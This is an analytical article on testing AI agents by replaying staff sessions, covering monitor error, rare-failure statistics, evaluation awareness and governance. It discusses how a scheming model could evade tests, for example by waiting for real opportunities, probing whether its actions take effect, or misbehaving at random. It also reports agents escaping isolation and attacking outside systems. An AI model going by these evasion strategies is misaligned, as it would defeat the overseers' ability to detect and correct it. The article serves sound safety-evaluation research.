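All this makes it harder to interpret one of OpenAI's main findings about Astra. The company replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, and its monitor rated the new final turns for severity from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user probably wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Astra received 34 flags at level 3, 53% fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol's 73, and the difference is too large to plausibly be chance. Neither model received any at level 4.

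The true improvement could be larger or smaller than 53%, depending on the monitor's errors. If the monitor wrongly flagged 0.05% of good turns, it would have produced about 27 false flags for each model. That would leave about 46 real cases for GPT-5.6 Sol and 7 for Astra, a drop of 85%.

But this assumes that the monitor was equally accurate for both models, an assumption that *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) calls judge invariance. OpenAI says it judged misalignment from the chain of thought, and Astra's chain of thought reveals less. If both models had misbehaved equally often, a monitor that caught 90% of GPT-5.6 Sol's severe cases but only 42% of Astra's would still have produced the same 73 flags for Sol and 34 for Astra.

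A difference that large seems unlikely for deleted data or a bypassed safeguard, because OpenAI's tests suggest that highly destructive actions are usually obvious without the reasoning. Subtler faults, such as overstating confidence, are more likely to be missed. OpenAI usually rates these as less severe, and flags at levels 1 and 2 fell from 19.46% of tasks to 13.62%.

Astra also wrote that it might be in an evaluation in 9.6% of the simulated sessions, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When the tasks where either model did so were excluded, the drop in severe flags was similar, at about 57%. This makes it less likely that Astra only looked better because it recognised the test, although the check would miss cases where it did so without writing it down.

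OpenAI could reduce the uncertainty by having people read all 107 severe flags. It could also plant the same known faults in both models' sessions, without changing either model's reasoning style, and check whether the monitor catches fewer of them in Astra's sessions.

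## Can ordinary use reveal failures that are rare or deliberately withheld?

A sample of ordinary work can show that a failure is uncommon, but not that it never happens. If the failure occurs at random, evaluators can learn a lot from larger and better-chosen samples. Larger samples help much less if a model behaves well until it has a real opportunity to do harm, because every safe test differs from that opportunity in a way the model might notice.

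### What does a clean sample prove?

If the true failure rate is p, the chance that an evaluator finds no failures in n independent sessions is (1 − p)^n. When the evaluator finds none, the 95% upper bound on the rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, which is about 3/n for a large sample. For 120,000 sessions, roughly the number of staff trajectories that OpenAI sampled, the bound is 1 in 40,000. A company whose agents run a million sessions a month could find no failures in a sample of that size and still have 25 failures a month.

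The true bound is often weaker. A thousand nearly identical sessions from one engineer provide much less information than a thousand unrelated ones. The formula also assumes that the monitor catches every failure. If it catches only a fifth of them, the bound rises to 1 in 8,000. In a replay, the bound applies to single turns, so the failure rate per session could be several times higher.

Williams and colleagues use the example of a once-in-10-million catastrophe. One million replays would give about a 10% chance of seeing at least one case, and raising that chance to 95% would take about 30 million replays.

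### Sampling where failures are likely

Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions of their method could use stratified sampling. The evaluator samples more heavily from groups of sessions where failures seem likelier, then reweights the results to match real use. In this invented example, agents have unusually wide permissions in 1% of sessions:

| | High-permission sessions | All other sessions |
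|---|---|---|
| Share of real use | 1% | 99% |
| Sessions sampled | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Failures found | 10 | 0 |
| Estimated failures per million sessions of all kinds | 2 | 0 |
| 95% upper bound on that figure | about 3.4 | about 59 |

The overall estimate is 0.01 × 10/50,000, or 2 failures per million sessions. The sample of other sessions contained no failures, but this only shows that their failure rate is probably below 3/50,000, or 60 per million. Since they make up 99% of use, they could add about 59 failures per million, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from them.

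A uniform sample of 100,000 sessions would have included only about 1,000 with high permissions, and would have had an 82% chance of containing no failures. In that case, the evaluator would have reported an upper bound of 30 failures per million sessions. Stratified sampling gives a looser overall bound in this example, but it shows that high-permission sessions fail about once in 5,000. That rate is much more useful to know than a tighter overall bound if an agent could destroy a month of results in those sessions.

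Evaluators can also use a score that predicts which sessions went wrong. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026), which covers simpler models that sort items into categories, recommends using such a score within each group. The score directs human reviewers to the most informative cases, and the grouping gives some protection if the score is unreliable.

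### Making a model fail more often

A model can give a harmful reply to a request it usually handles well, because it chooses its words partly at random. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 direct requests for harmful help, with no tricks to get round the models' training. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When the researchers sampled 10,000 replies to each request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of them. These figures aren't estimates for staff work, because the requests all sought harmful help, but they show that a single good reply is weak evidence that a model will always handle a prompt safely.

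Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to avoid drawing so many replies. They made an unsafe version of each model by changing its internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, and drew replies from that version. They weighted each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. For example, if 200 of 1,000 replies are harmful and each is a thousand times more likely under the unsafe version, the estimate for the original model is 200/1,000 × 1/1,000, or 2 in 10,000.

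This method matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. But even innocent rewording of a request could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate figure for one prompt may be far off for similar prompts.

The unsafe version also has to fail in the same ways as the original. If it rarely produces one kind of failure, the estimate will usually be too low. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) tested how well several methods reproduce a model's real failures, using a billion short replies from a very small model for comparison. No method was faithful while using little compute. Prompting and changing the activations needed little compute but soon stopped improving. Training the model on real examples caught up with those two methods only after about a million calls to the model, and with that many calls plain sampling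 would have found about ten examples of even the rarest behaviour tested.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) proposes a method that doesn't require building an unsafe version of the model. It samples from the original model and uses more of the sampling budget on promising partial replies. These experiments all used single replies to prompts. An agent session with hundreds of tool calls takes much more compute to sample even once, so the savings would be valuable there, but the methods would also have to account for what the tools return.

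### Forecasting from near misses

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by Anthropic researchers, tries to predict failures before any have appeared. It measures each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the query produces a given behaviour. A query may have a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing dangerous instructions even if every reply so far has been safe.

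They found that the highest elicitation probabilities grow predictably with the number of queries. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries typically has a 1 in 10,000 (10^−4) chance of causing a failure, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 1,000 (10^−3) chance. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, and the method assumes that it shrinks by the same proportion with every tenfold increase in queries. The forecast for the riskiest query is then 10^−2.25, or about 0.6%, among 10,000 queries and about 10^−1.7, or 2%, among 100,000.

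When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten of the true value. They also forecast fairly accurately how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet was to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers under different standing instructions. But those were multiple-choice questions, and a model's answers may not match what it does during open-ended work.

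The method uses only the ten highest probabilities in the sample, so a few unusual queries can change the forecast. It also assumes that later queries are of the same kind as earlier ones. Even a smooth trend cannot be used to predict a failure that depends on something no query in the sample contains, such as convincing evidence that the model's actions will have real effects.

### What if a model is waiting for a real opportunity?

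A capable model with harmful goals could plan to pass its tests and act on those goals later. Vojta's forum essay *If This Were a Test, How Much Would It Cost?* examines whether testing would catch such a model, without claiming that one is likely to exist.

*Bounding eval awareness of ~human-level AI across the safe-to-dangerous shift*, another forum post, gives the main reason to think ordinary use wouldn't reveal deliberately withheld failures. A test of an untrusted model has to limit the harm the model can do, while a useful deployment has to give it some power to affect the world, and therefore to do harm. This difference remains however realistic the test is in other ways. A model that could detect it could behave well whenever its situation might be safe and misbehave only when the situation was clearly dangerous. Its test results would look the same as those of a model that always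 behaves well.

Evaluators can't directly measure whether a new model can detect the difference either. They would have to observe the model in real deployment, but they need the answer to decide whether to deploy it.

*Deployment Awareness Matters More Than Evaluation Awareness*, a companion essay by Vojta, points out that such a model would only need to recognise a few real opportunities to misbehave, not recognise tests. If it could be confident that its situation was real in only 1% of high-stakes sessions, it could behave well in the other 99%, whether or not they were tests, and lose little by waiting. Low rates of evaluation awareness, like those in replayed ChatGPT conversations, therefore can't rule out this strategy.

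### Does replaying real work remove the difference?

Replaying a plain chat may come close to real use, because the model's only action is to write a reply and the conversation so far doesn't show whether a person will read it. But most plain chats offer little opportunity for serious harm.

To test agents, the company can supply real requests, files and earlier work. This weakens one of Vojta's main arguments, that a model could judge whether its situation is real by estimating how hard it would be to fake. An outsider would find it extremely hard to invent a large, consistent collection of an AI company's research data, but the company already has one. A candidate that finds such data can conclude that the company is involved, but not that the session is real. Vojta considers tests on real tasks the most promising countermeasure.

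The company still has to isolate the replayed session from the outside world. Vojta gives the example of testing whether a model would sabotage a grant proposal that the researcher has already submitted. The evaluator would have to hide the confirmation email and the status shown on the funder's website, and the model might still notice that the deadline has passed. Similarly, in a replayed research session, an agent asked to rescue a failing training run might find a later report describing how the run ended.

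OpenAI's tool simulator can read live services but can't change them. A cautious model could therefore make a harmless change to an outside system, check whether the change really happened, and misbehave only if it did. The simulator could falsely report that the change had worked, but some evidence is hard to fake. Vojta suggests that the model could write a message to a blockchain, a public shared ledger, and later see it recorded there.

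Checks like this might reveal what the model is doing. A commenter on Vojta's essay suggests treating unnecessary exploration as a warning sign. Vojta agrees that this could work for simple tasks but thinks a model doing difficult work would gather the same evidence just by doing the work. For example, an agent running experiments on a cluster has to read the results, and thousands of detailed, consistent results would take a lot of work to fake.

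### Misbehaving at random

A model could also pass tests without being able to tell them apart from real work. Vojta imagines one that misbehaves at random in 1 of every 10,000 interactions. It would have about a 90% chance of passing 1,000 tests, but in millions of real interactions a day, it would misbehave hundreds of times. It might be difficult for the model to carry out this plan without leaving signs of it in its chain of thought, but Vojta doesn't think developers should rely on that.

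Large samples of real work are much better at catching this strategy, especially if evaluators choose sessions that offer a real opportunity for harm. If only 1% of sessions offer one, a uniform sample of 120,000 would include about 1,200 and have an 11% chance of catching the model at least once. A stratified sample with 50,000 such sessions would have a 99% chance. But if the model misbehaved in only 1 of every million opportunities, the same stratified sample would have about a 5% chance of catching it. These figures assume that the monitor recognises the misbehaviour when it happens.

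### Could people show that the model can't tell?

The most direct reply to the safe-to-dangerous argument is that a limited model may be unable to use the difference between safe and dangerous situations. *Bounding eval awareness of ~human-level AI across the safe-to-dangerous shift* proposes checking this for models at roughly the level of human experts by using people in place of the untrusted model.

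A team of experts would work in some environments that were restricted like tests and others that were dangerous in the same ways as real deployment, with access to coding tools, a computing cluster and the internet. The experts would try to tell which were which, for example by checking whether the tools returned realistic information. If they couldn't, that would be some evidence that a model of similar ability couldn't either.

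Models are better than people at some parts of this task, such as inferring hidden facts from small details in a text. The post therefore also suggests using the correct answers to train the model itself to label records of the experts' sessions as test or deployment. The model wouldn't have to take any actions, and the proposers think an expert-level model would be unlikely to resist this training. They would then test it on kinds of environment it hadn't trained on.

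The main gap they identify in the proposal is that a model might notice something in the text that helps it decide where to look next, while the experts have to explore without that help. The exercise would also be expensive, because domain experts would have to spend time in realistic environments. A cheaper version would use records from a model the company has already deployed, but that model may not be trying hard to tell the difference. The post proposes the exercise but reports no results.

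A commenter objects that the model needs to find only one situation that nobody could have faked. If the experts failed to recognise any of 1,000 independent real settings as real, the 95% upper bound on the share they could recognise would be 0.3%. Among a billion deployments, that would still allow up to 3 million recognisable ones. The exercise could show that a model will usually be unsure whether a setting is real, but that may not be enough if a single failure would be catastrophic.

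A company can also change the deployment to match the test. If agents can't start training jobs in tests, the company can stop them from doing so when staff use them. This removes that difference between testing and deployment, but makes the agents less useful. Vojta expects the most valuable tasks to need the most access, and thinks companies under time pressure will probably grant it.

Researchers have also tried changing a model's activations during a test so that it behaves as it would in deployment. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, they trained a model to add type hints, a kind of annotation in Python code, more often when it recognised an evaluation. Changing its activations suppressed this recognition, and the model then behaved as it did in deployment. This is encouraging, but the behaviour was harmless and the researchers had trained it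 in. Suppressing signs of a test may also not be enough to convince a more cautious model that an opportunity to misbehave is real.

A commenter on Vojta's companion essay questions whether the distinction between tests and deployment is the right one to study. A model might instead look for settings with weak monitoring, or for a particular organisation where it could do a lot of harm. Researchers could then show that the model can't reliably tell tests from deployment and still miss the condition it acts on.

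### Why new permissions defeat old records

Replay can reveal a new model's unfamiliar behaviour with existing tools, as it did with calculator hacking. It is much less useful when the company gives the new model a tool or permission that its predecessor never had.

Suppose agents get a new permission to approve changes to production systems and will use it in 2% of sessions. The overall failure rate will be 0.98 × r₁ + 0.02 × r₂, where r₁ is the rate in familiar work and r₂ is the rate in sessions using the permission. Old records can help estimate r₁, but not r₂, because they contain no sessions using the permission. Even if the familiar work never failed, the overall rate could be as high as 2%. Reweighting the old records doesn't help, because there are no relevant sessions to give more weight to.

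The evaluator may find some misuse by giving the candidate the new permission while replaying old sessions. But staff wrote those requests for an agent that couldn't approve changes, so few would lead naturally to an approval. The old agent may also have told the user that a person had to approve the work. A candidate continuing that session would have less reason to use the permission than in one written with the permission in mind.

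Williams and colleagues acknowledge that stratified sampling can't solve this problem if old prefixes don't bring out the new risk. A company could test the permission on re-created tasks first, then give it to a few closely monitored staff and use their sessions to improve the forecast. Jones and colleagues note that a small trial like this can make the sample more representative but can't anticipate later changes in use. Staff may begin with low-risk approvals and only later let the agent approve changes they haven't read.

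### What auditing agents add

OpenAI's auditing agents try to provoke failures, and they use the result of each attempt to plan the next. If a model honestly reports that a validation check has blocked its work, for example, the auditing agent might add a deadline, make the check look faulty, or give the model permission to edit the check. The search can therefore reach a combination of conditions that might not appear in millions of ordinary sessions.

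Auditing agents can also help study a new permission by using it in thousands of invented tasks before any staff member has it. When the agents find a failure that existing tests miss, OpenAI checks the finding and builds a fixed test from it. The company plans to make these searches a core source of evidence in its arguments that a model is safe.

Jones and colleagues warn that such searches can find failures too rare to ever occur in practice, and can miss serious ones by looking in the wrong place or stopping too early.

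Records of ordinary work can help with the first problem. Suppose auditors find that a model removes a blocking check in 20% of runs when it has a deadline and permission to edit the check. If 0.05% of staff sessions meet both conditions, the expected failure rate is 0.0005 × 20%, or 1 in 10,000 sessions. This estimate is rough, because auditors tend to find the most provocative version of a situation and real ones may be milder. The evaluator could improve it by replaying the matching staff sessions.

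Auditing agents are less likely to expose a model that is waiting for a real opportunity, because their environments also have to be safe. More realistic scenarios may help a little. Anthropic tested two ways of making the scenarios in its auditing tool, Petri, more realistic, and both made the 10 models it audited less likely to recognise a test, though the models still sometimes did. This added realism might lead a careless model to misbehave in a scenario it wrongly believed was real, but not a model that waited for stronger evidence.

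An AI company can prepare for that possibility by testing its safeguards separately from the model's intentions. OpenAI did this when it told GPT-6 Astra to hide sabotage and checked whether the company's monitors caught it. This test doesn't require the model to reveal any plan of its own, but the result is reassuring only if the model tries as hard to evade the monitors when told to as it would in pursuit of its own goals.

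## What makes this hard to do inside an AI company?

The best evidence about how a model behaves in a company's own work comes from letting staff use it, but the company needs the evaluation before it gives staff the model. It can partly solve this problem by replaying an older model's sessions with the new model, but then it has to keep and reuse records that contain private messages and passwords. The company also has to decide what result would lead it to withhold a useful new model from its own researchers.

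### Testing a model before anyone uses it

OpenAI partly addresses this by widening access in stages. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides the process into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The table draws on the detailed account in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

| Stage | Where the model works | What OpenAI checks before the model moves on |
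|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated environments with no internet connection | Tests for specific failures, tests of how easily monitors can catch misbehaviour, and replays of recorded Codex sessions |
| Internal deployment | Staff's real work, with access to the internet, Slack, source code and internal systems | Behaviour in staff work, alerts from the monitors, further safety tests and, for the most capable models, tests by outsiders |
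| External deployment | Customers and the public | There is no later stage, but OpenAI investigates misuse and misbehaviour |

To advance, a model has to pass a safety review that also covers its safeguards. Replay helps OpenAI decide whether to give the model to staff, and staff use then helps it decide whether to release the model to the public. OpenAI describes giving staff the model as a large change in risk, because the model's actions can then directly affect the systems the company uses to build and run its products.

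Even with staging, a test before internal deployment can come after the first serious failure, because models already do demanding work in the research stage. OpenAI gives the example of 10,000 agents working together on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. The attack on Hugging Face also began in this stage, as did an incident in September 2026 in which a model in training reached the internet through a misconfigured network service. OpenAI accepts that it can't yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research, so it depends mainly on isolation and monitoring.

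A small trial with staff also gives limited evidence. If 50 employees each run 20 sessions a day for ten days and none of the 10,000 sessions goes wrong, the whole company could still see about 300 failures a month when it runs a million sessions a month. The first users may also choose easy tasks or watch the agent unusually closely.

Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), relaying interviews by Axios, reports that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic think some of their new models may stay inside the companies. OpenAI does many of its checks, including the outside tests, just before public release. If it followed that schedule for a model it never planned to release, staff would use the model indefinitely without those checks. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a system inside the company doesn't eliminate the risks.

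### Whose work can the company reuse?

Williams and colleagues filtered ChatGPT traffic to exclude business customers and anyone who hadn't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. OpenAI can't easily find out how different the excluded conversations are, because it would have to analyse them. A business customer could run the graders on its own records and send OpenAI only the totals, but it would need the graders and someone to check them.

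The rule about users' permission didn't apply to the part of the study that used OpenAI employees' coding sessions, which raise different privacy problems. An employee may find it harder to refuse an employer than a user does to change a setting. An agent that searches Slack can also copy messages from colleagues who don't know the session exists, and those messages might mention somebody's illness or a complaint about a manager.

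OpenAI already monitors all internal use of its frontier models with tools. Employees who accept monitoring for dangerous actions might still object to evaluators keeping their sessions for years and rerunning them with every new model. If they then do sensitive work without the agent, the records will become less representative. A company could limit both problems by telling staff which sessions it keeps and forbidding managers to use those sessions to assess performance.

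### Passwords, research secrets and theft

A trajectory contains whatever the agent's tools returned, which can include working passwords. For example, when GPT-6 Astra took an access token from a running service to investigate duplicate notifications, the tool's response would have put that token in the record. If an evaluator replays the session and the tool simulator repeats the old response, the candidate model gets the token too.

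The evaluator can replace the token with a fake one. The simulator then has to accept the fake wherever the real one would have worked, or the candidate will face an obstacle that the old model didn't. The company should also cancel any real credentials it finds in the records, so a thief can't use them.

Cancelling the passwords in a research session doesn't protect the rest of it. A stolen collection of complete sessions could give a competitor or a foreign government unpublished training methods, code and experimental results. It could also show an attacker which actions the monitors missed. One of the company's own agents might steal it, since the models that attacked Hugging Face in July also broke into part of OpenAI's internal research systems.

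The Indian Express reports that OpenAI recommends storing agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them, such as storage that lets each file be written only once. This stops an agent from changing a transcript to hide what it did, but it doesn't stop anyone from reading the file. It could also make it harder to delete a private message or password found in a transcript later.

Deleting the full records early would reduce the risk of theft but make some useful tests impossible. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes how OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident with its new monitoring in place. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their isolated environment and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI built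 this monitoring after the incident, so the result is weaker evidence that it would catch an unfamiliar attack. Still, OpenAI could not have run the test from a short summary of the incident.

A reasonable compromise might be to keep the original records for a limited time, with very restricted access, and give most evaluators a cleaned copy.

### What cleaning the records can change

OpenAI removed account-linked identifiers and other identifying details from chats before using them to make forecasts for GPT-5.5, which may have distorted the results. The distortion could be worse in agent sessions. Suppose a researcher asks an agent to delete the old files in Priya's folder but leave Tom's alone. If the anonymization software replaces both names with "[NAME]", the model being tested can't tell which folder to use. It may delete the wrong files, and a grader may blame it for a serious error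 that the missing names caused. The odd wording could also make the model suspect it is being tested.

Giving each name its own invented replacement, and using it throughout the session, would keep the two folders distinct. This takes care because the replacements also have to match in the files, the tool responses and the simulator's database. Some details also carry information that a random replacement would lose. For example, a server called "prod-3" probably runs a live product, and an agent that restarts it without asking takes a bigger risk than one that restarts "test-3".

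The evaluator could instead discard every session that contains something sensitive, but those sessions may be the most dangerous. In an invented example, 10% of sessions contain credentials, and 1% of those go wrong, compared with 0.1% of the others. The true failure rate is 0.19%, but the evaluator would measure only 0.1% after discarding the sessions with credentials.

### What does it cost?

OpenAI says replay takes less labour than writing tests. It says the infrastructure only has to be built once, after which evaluators can reuse the conversations and graders, and that coverage improves as they use more computing power. For chat, each prefix needs one new reply and then a grade for every fault. Checking 100,000 replies for 20 faults therefore takes two million calls to a model that reasons at length before answering, or fewer if one call can grade several faults at once.

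Calling the engineering "one-time" seems optimistic. OpenAI has already had to replace the software that generated its replies, and it later changed its measurements so much that it couldn't check the GPT-5.5 forecasts. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says the simulations will also need to improve as models get better at spotting artificial details. For agents, engineers also have to save the state of the code while the original session is running.

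Nubank, a digital bank, had a similar experience. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how it simulates conversations with its AI customer-service agents before customers use them. Running 100 simulated conversations takes less than ten minutes, and most of the engineering effort went into connecting the simulation to the bank's systems. Nubank used invented responses for tools that change something, such as a customer's account, so it didn't test what those changes would do. Nubank also warns that if simulated records don't match the format of real ones, reconciling them can take as much time as the simulation saves.

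The best public figure for the computing power needed to check agents is for live monitoring. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, OpenAI estimated in August 2026 that its monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power that the monitored models use to produce output. This figure doesn't cover replay, which requires generating new output, simulating tool responses and grading, while a monitor checks output that the model is producing anyway.

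Replay could still use less computing power overall, because the evaluator needs only a sample. Suppose replaying and grading a session takes three times as much computing power as the original session. If a company runs ten million sessions and replays 120,000 of them, replay adds 3.6% to the computing power used for those sessions. This percentage would rise sharply if evaluators wanted to find failures that happen once in a million sessions.

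People's time may be the tighter limit. In OpenAI's replay of 54,218 coding tasks, the monitor gave about 7,400 of GPT-6 Astra's final turns one of the two lowest severity ratings above zero. At ten minutes each, reading them would take one person more than 1,200 hours, or about 31 working weeks. The 34 severe flags would take less than a day. A company will concentrate on the severe flags, but it then has to trust that the monitor sorted all the flags correctly.

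OpenAI also uses models to sort alerts from live work before people see them. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers followed by a human response. The first layer uses probes of the model's internal activity, and the last is an automated investigation. In August, OpenAI expected staff to pause any activity that had probably crossed a critical security boundary if they couldn't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. Under such a rule, slow investigations interrupt research.

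### When the test becomes training data

A replay is an independent test only if the candidate model hasn't already learned from the same sessions. This is hard to ensure with ChatGPT conversations, because the same user permission lets OpenAI use them for both evaluation and training. None of the five steps Williams and colleagues describe involves checking whether the candidate trained on the conversations.

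Suppose 30% of the prefixes also appeared in the candidate's training data, where trainers had corrected the old model's mistakes. If the candidate fails on 0.02% of those prefixes and 0.1% of new ones, the replay gives a rate of 0.076%, about a quarter too low. An evaluator with access to the training records could find the problem by comparing failure rates between the two groups. Replaying only sessions newer than the training data would avoid it.

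Training can also contaminate an evaluation without using the same sessions. Suppose an evaluator finds 50 sessions in which the candidate exceeds its permissions, engineers build training tasks that resemble them, and the evaluator then reruns the original 50. An improvement might mean that the model has learned to respect permissions, or only that it has learned to handle those situations. The company can reduce this risk by randomly choosing some projects to set aside for testing before anyone looks for failures. It should set aside every session from those projects, because two sessions on the same code may be nearly identical.

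Sessions kept for testing may contain the only known examples of a dangerous fault, so keeping them out of training can make the fault harder to fix. If the fault is serious enough, the company should train on those sessions to fix it and accept that it will need a new test.

The graders need similar protection. If training rewards a model for satisfying the same grader that later evaluates it, the model may learn what the grader misses. The guidelines reported by The Indian Express recommend hiding the chain of thought from automated graders during training, to reduce the model's incentive to disguise its reasoning.

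### Who decides what is bad enough?

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes how the company makes decisions about dangerous capabilities. A group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership can approve or reject them. A committee of the board oversees these decisions. The framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which leaves a lot to judgement.

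OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a rate of misbehaviour above which it wouldn't release a model to staff. Its training guidelines do recommend setting blocking thresholds for how often a model recognises a test, so the company has accepted the principle of such limits.

Choosing a threshold for replay is difficult because the forecasts can be far off. Suppose a company decides that no fault may occur more than 10 times in 100,000 turns. The typical forecast in the ChatGPT study was off by a factor of 1.5, and to allow for that, the company would reject any model with a forecast above 6.7 per 100,000. But the worst forecast was too low by a factor of 21. To allow for an error that large, the company would have to lower the cutoff to about 0.5 per 100,000. Almost no model would pass, and OpenAI says its method can't be expected to measure faults rarer than that.

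A company could use the forecasts more cautiously, by having people investigate any bad forecast and never approving a model on a good forecast alone. It would also need to set the thresholds before seeing the results and record every exception, because there is strong pressure to move the thresholds. Researchers want the new model for their own work, and a delay may help competitors.

OpenAI acknowledged this pressure in November 2026, when it cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common industry standards, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). California alleges in a lawsuit that OpenAI's culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports. Whether or not the allegation is true, any company that evaluates its own products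 has a conflict of interest.

Staff also have to follow written rules under pressure. When the model in training reached the internet on 20 September, monitoring detected it within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work, which seems longer than the August rule allowed. OpenAI has since described a central control that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, though somebody still has to decide to give it.

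### How would the evidence enter a safety case?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It treats full safety cases, like those used in aviation or nuclear power, as a goal. Its guidelines cover only training, so they don't yet set out what a company should show before giving staff a model.

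Evidence from real work can also inform OpenAI's decisions in other ways. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says the sources for its risk assessments include experience with other deployed models, monitoring after release and investigations of serious incidents. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research will examine the claim that models "have not attempted subversion during internal use", in work meant to complement OpenAI's safety cases. Records of staff using the models are the most direct evidence for or against that claim.

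A safety case would have to connect such records to an actual risk. Suppose replay finds that agents take a severe unauthorised action in 1 of every 10,000 sessions, and tests suggest that live monitoring stops 90% of such actions. Combining these figures gives an estimate of 1 harmful session in 100,000, but the true rate could be much higher if the grader used in the replay has the same weaknesses as the live monitor. The grader would then have missed many of the same actions, and the rate of 1 in 10,000 would cover mostly cases that monitoring would have stopped anyway. The safety case would need separate evidence about what both of them miss, perhaps from planted faults or from people reading unflagged sessions.

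### Has evidence from real use changed a decision?

The clearest case is the long-running model that OpenAI paused after limited internal use, though some of the failures that led to the pause occurred in internal evaluations.

OpenAI's other known delays were less clearly based on evidence from ordinary work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced a two-week pause in some training in August, after the Hugging Face incident and signs that Astra might have dangerous hacking abilities. The September incident led OpenAI to stop training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. Both pauses followed failures during training or testing. Exame reports that OpenAI also postponed GPT-6.1 Astra to allow more time to meet its safety criteria, but this doesn't show whether the concern came from staff use or a purpose-written test. IT之家's *OpenAI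 自曝模型失控险情* adds that OpenAI expects its safety-case process to slow future releases.

OpenAI said in June 2026 that it had already used replay results to inform safeguards and deployment decisions, but it didn't name a decision that had changed. At the time, it was still using Challenging Prompts for its launch decisions. When it replayed staff coding sessions before deploying GPT-5.5, the new model was more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but OpenAI still released it. That may have been reasonable if the faults were minor or the safeguards caught them, but doing worse than the previous model in a replay was not enough to stop a release.

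## Can people outside the company run or check such evaluations?

People outside an AI company can replay public conversations using a new model to estimate roughly how often it will misbehave in ordinary chat. They can't do the same for research inside the company, because the records are private. To evaluate that work, they need access from the company, which sets most of the terms.

### Replaying public conversations

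Williams and colleagues tested whether outsiders could use WildChat, the public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, in place of OpenAI's private records. For each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, they took 100,000 random conversations, had that model rewrite the last reply, and compared the rate of each fault with its rate in real ChatGPT use.

Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. For a fault that occurs 100 times in 100,000 turns, an error of that size means a forecast of about 41 or 244 with WildChat, and about 57 or 175 with the private conversations. The WildChat forecasts also correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, which is clearly better than chance but too unreliable to settle a close comparison.

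Some individual forecasts were much worse than the average. Sheahan and Carroll ran the same test on five models, adding o3 and GPT-5, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate.

OpenAI's graders read the model's chain of thought when judging dishonesty, but outsiders usually can't see it. When Williams and colleagues hid it from the graders, the average error for misalignment rose from 2.5 to 3.1, which could be chance. With five models, it rose from 3.6 to 4.0. But the error for "concealed uncertainty", where a model hides its doubts from the user, roughly tripled.

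Outside researchers would face other difficulties that this experiment didn't test. OpenAI generated the replies with its full production software, so the results describe ChatGPT as people use it. Researchers using OpenAI's public API would test the model without ChatGPT's standing instructions and some of its safeguards. They would also usually have to wait until the model was public, and they couldn't check their forecasts without OpenAI's private figures.

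Public conversations are more useful for comparing companies, which can't share their private records with one another. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and asked GPT-5.4 whether each reply contained anything misaligned. Eleven of these models also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for simulating high-stakes situations. Both methods ranked the same model as better aligned in 53 of 55 pairs.

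This agreement is surprising, because most WildChat conversations are mundane and Petri's scenarios are designed to provoke serious misbehaviour. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that models that behave badly in ordinary conversations may also behave badly under pressure, or that Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect common faults such as invented facts. If the second explanation is right, the agreement provides little evidence about severe failures.

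The judge may also have favoured OpenAI's own models. Using o3 as the judge reversed only 5 of 105 pairs, but o3 is another OpenAI model and could have the same bias.

### Why does this say little about research agents?

WildChat contains almost no conversations that resemble long research sessions. About 67% of the sampled conversations had two user turns or fewer, and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

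Sheahan and Carroll report that forecast errors were about 37 times as large for the six faults that seemed most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished work, as for the other faults. This can't be the same kind of average as the 3.6 above, because six errors of at least 37 among the eight misalignment faults would give an average of at least 28. The larger figure uses raw ratios, which become very large when a count is close to zero. The forecasts were probably worse for these six faults, but the factor of 37 may exaggerate the difference.

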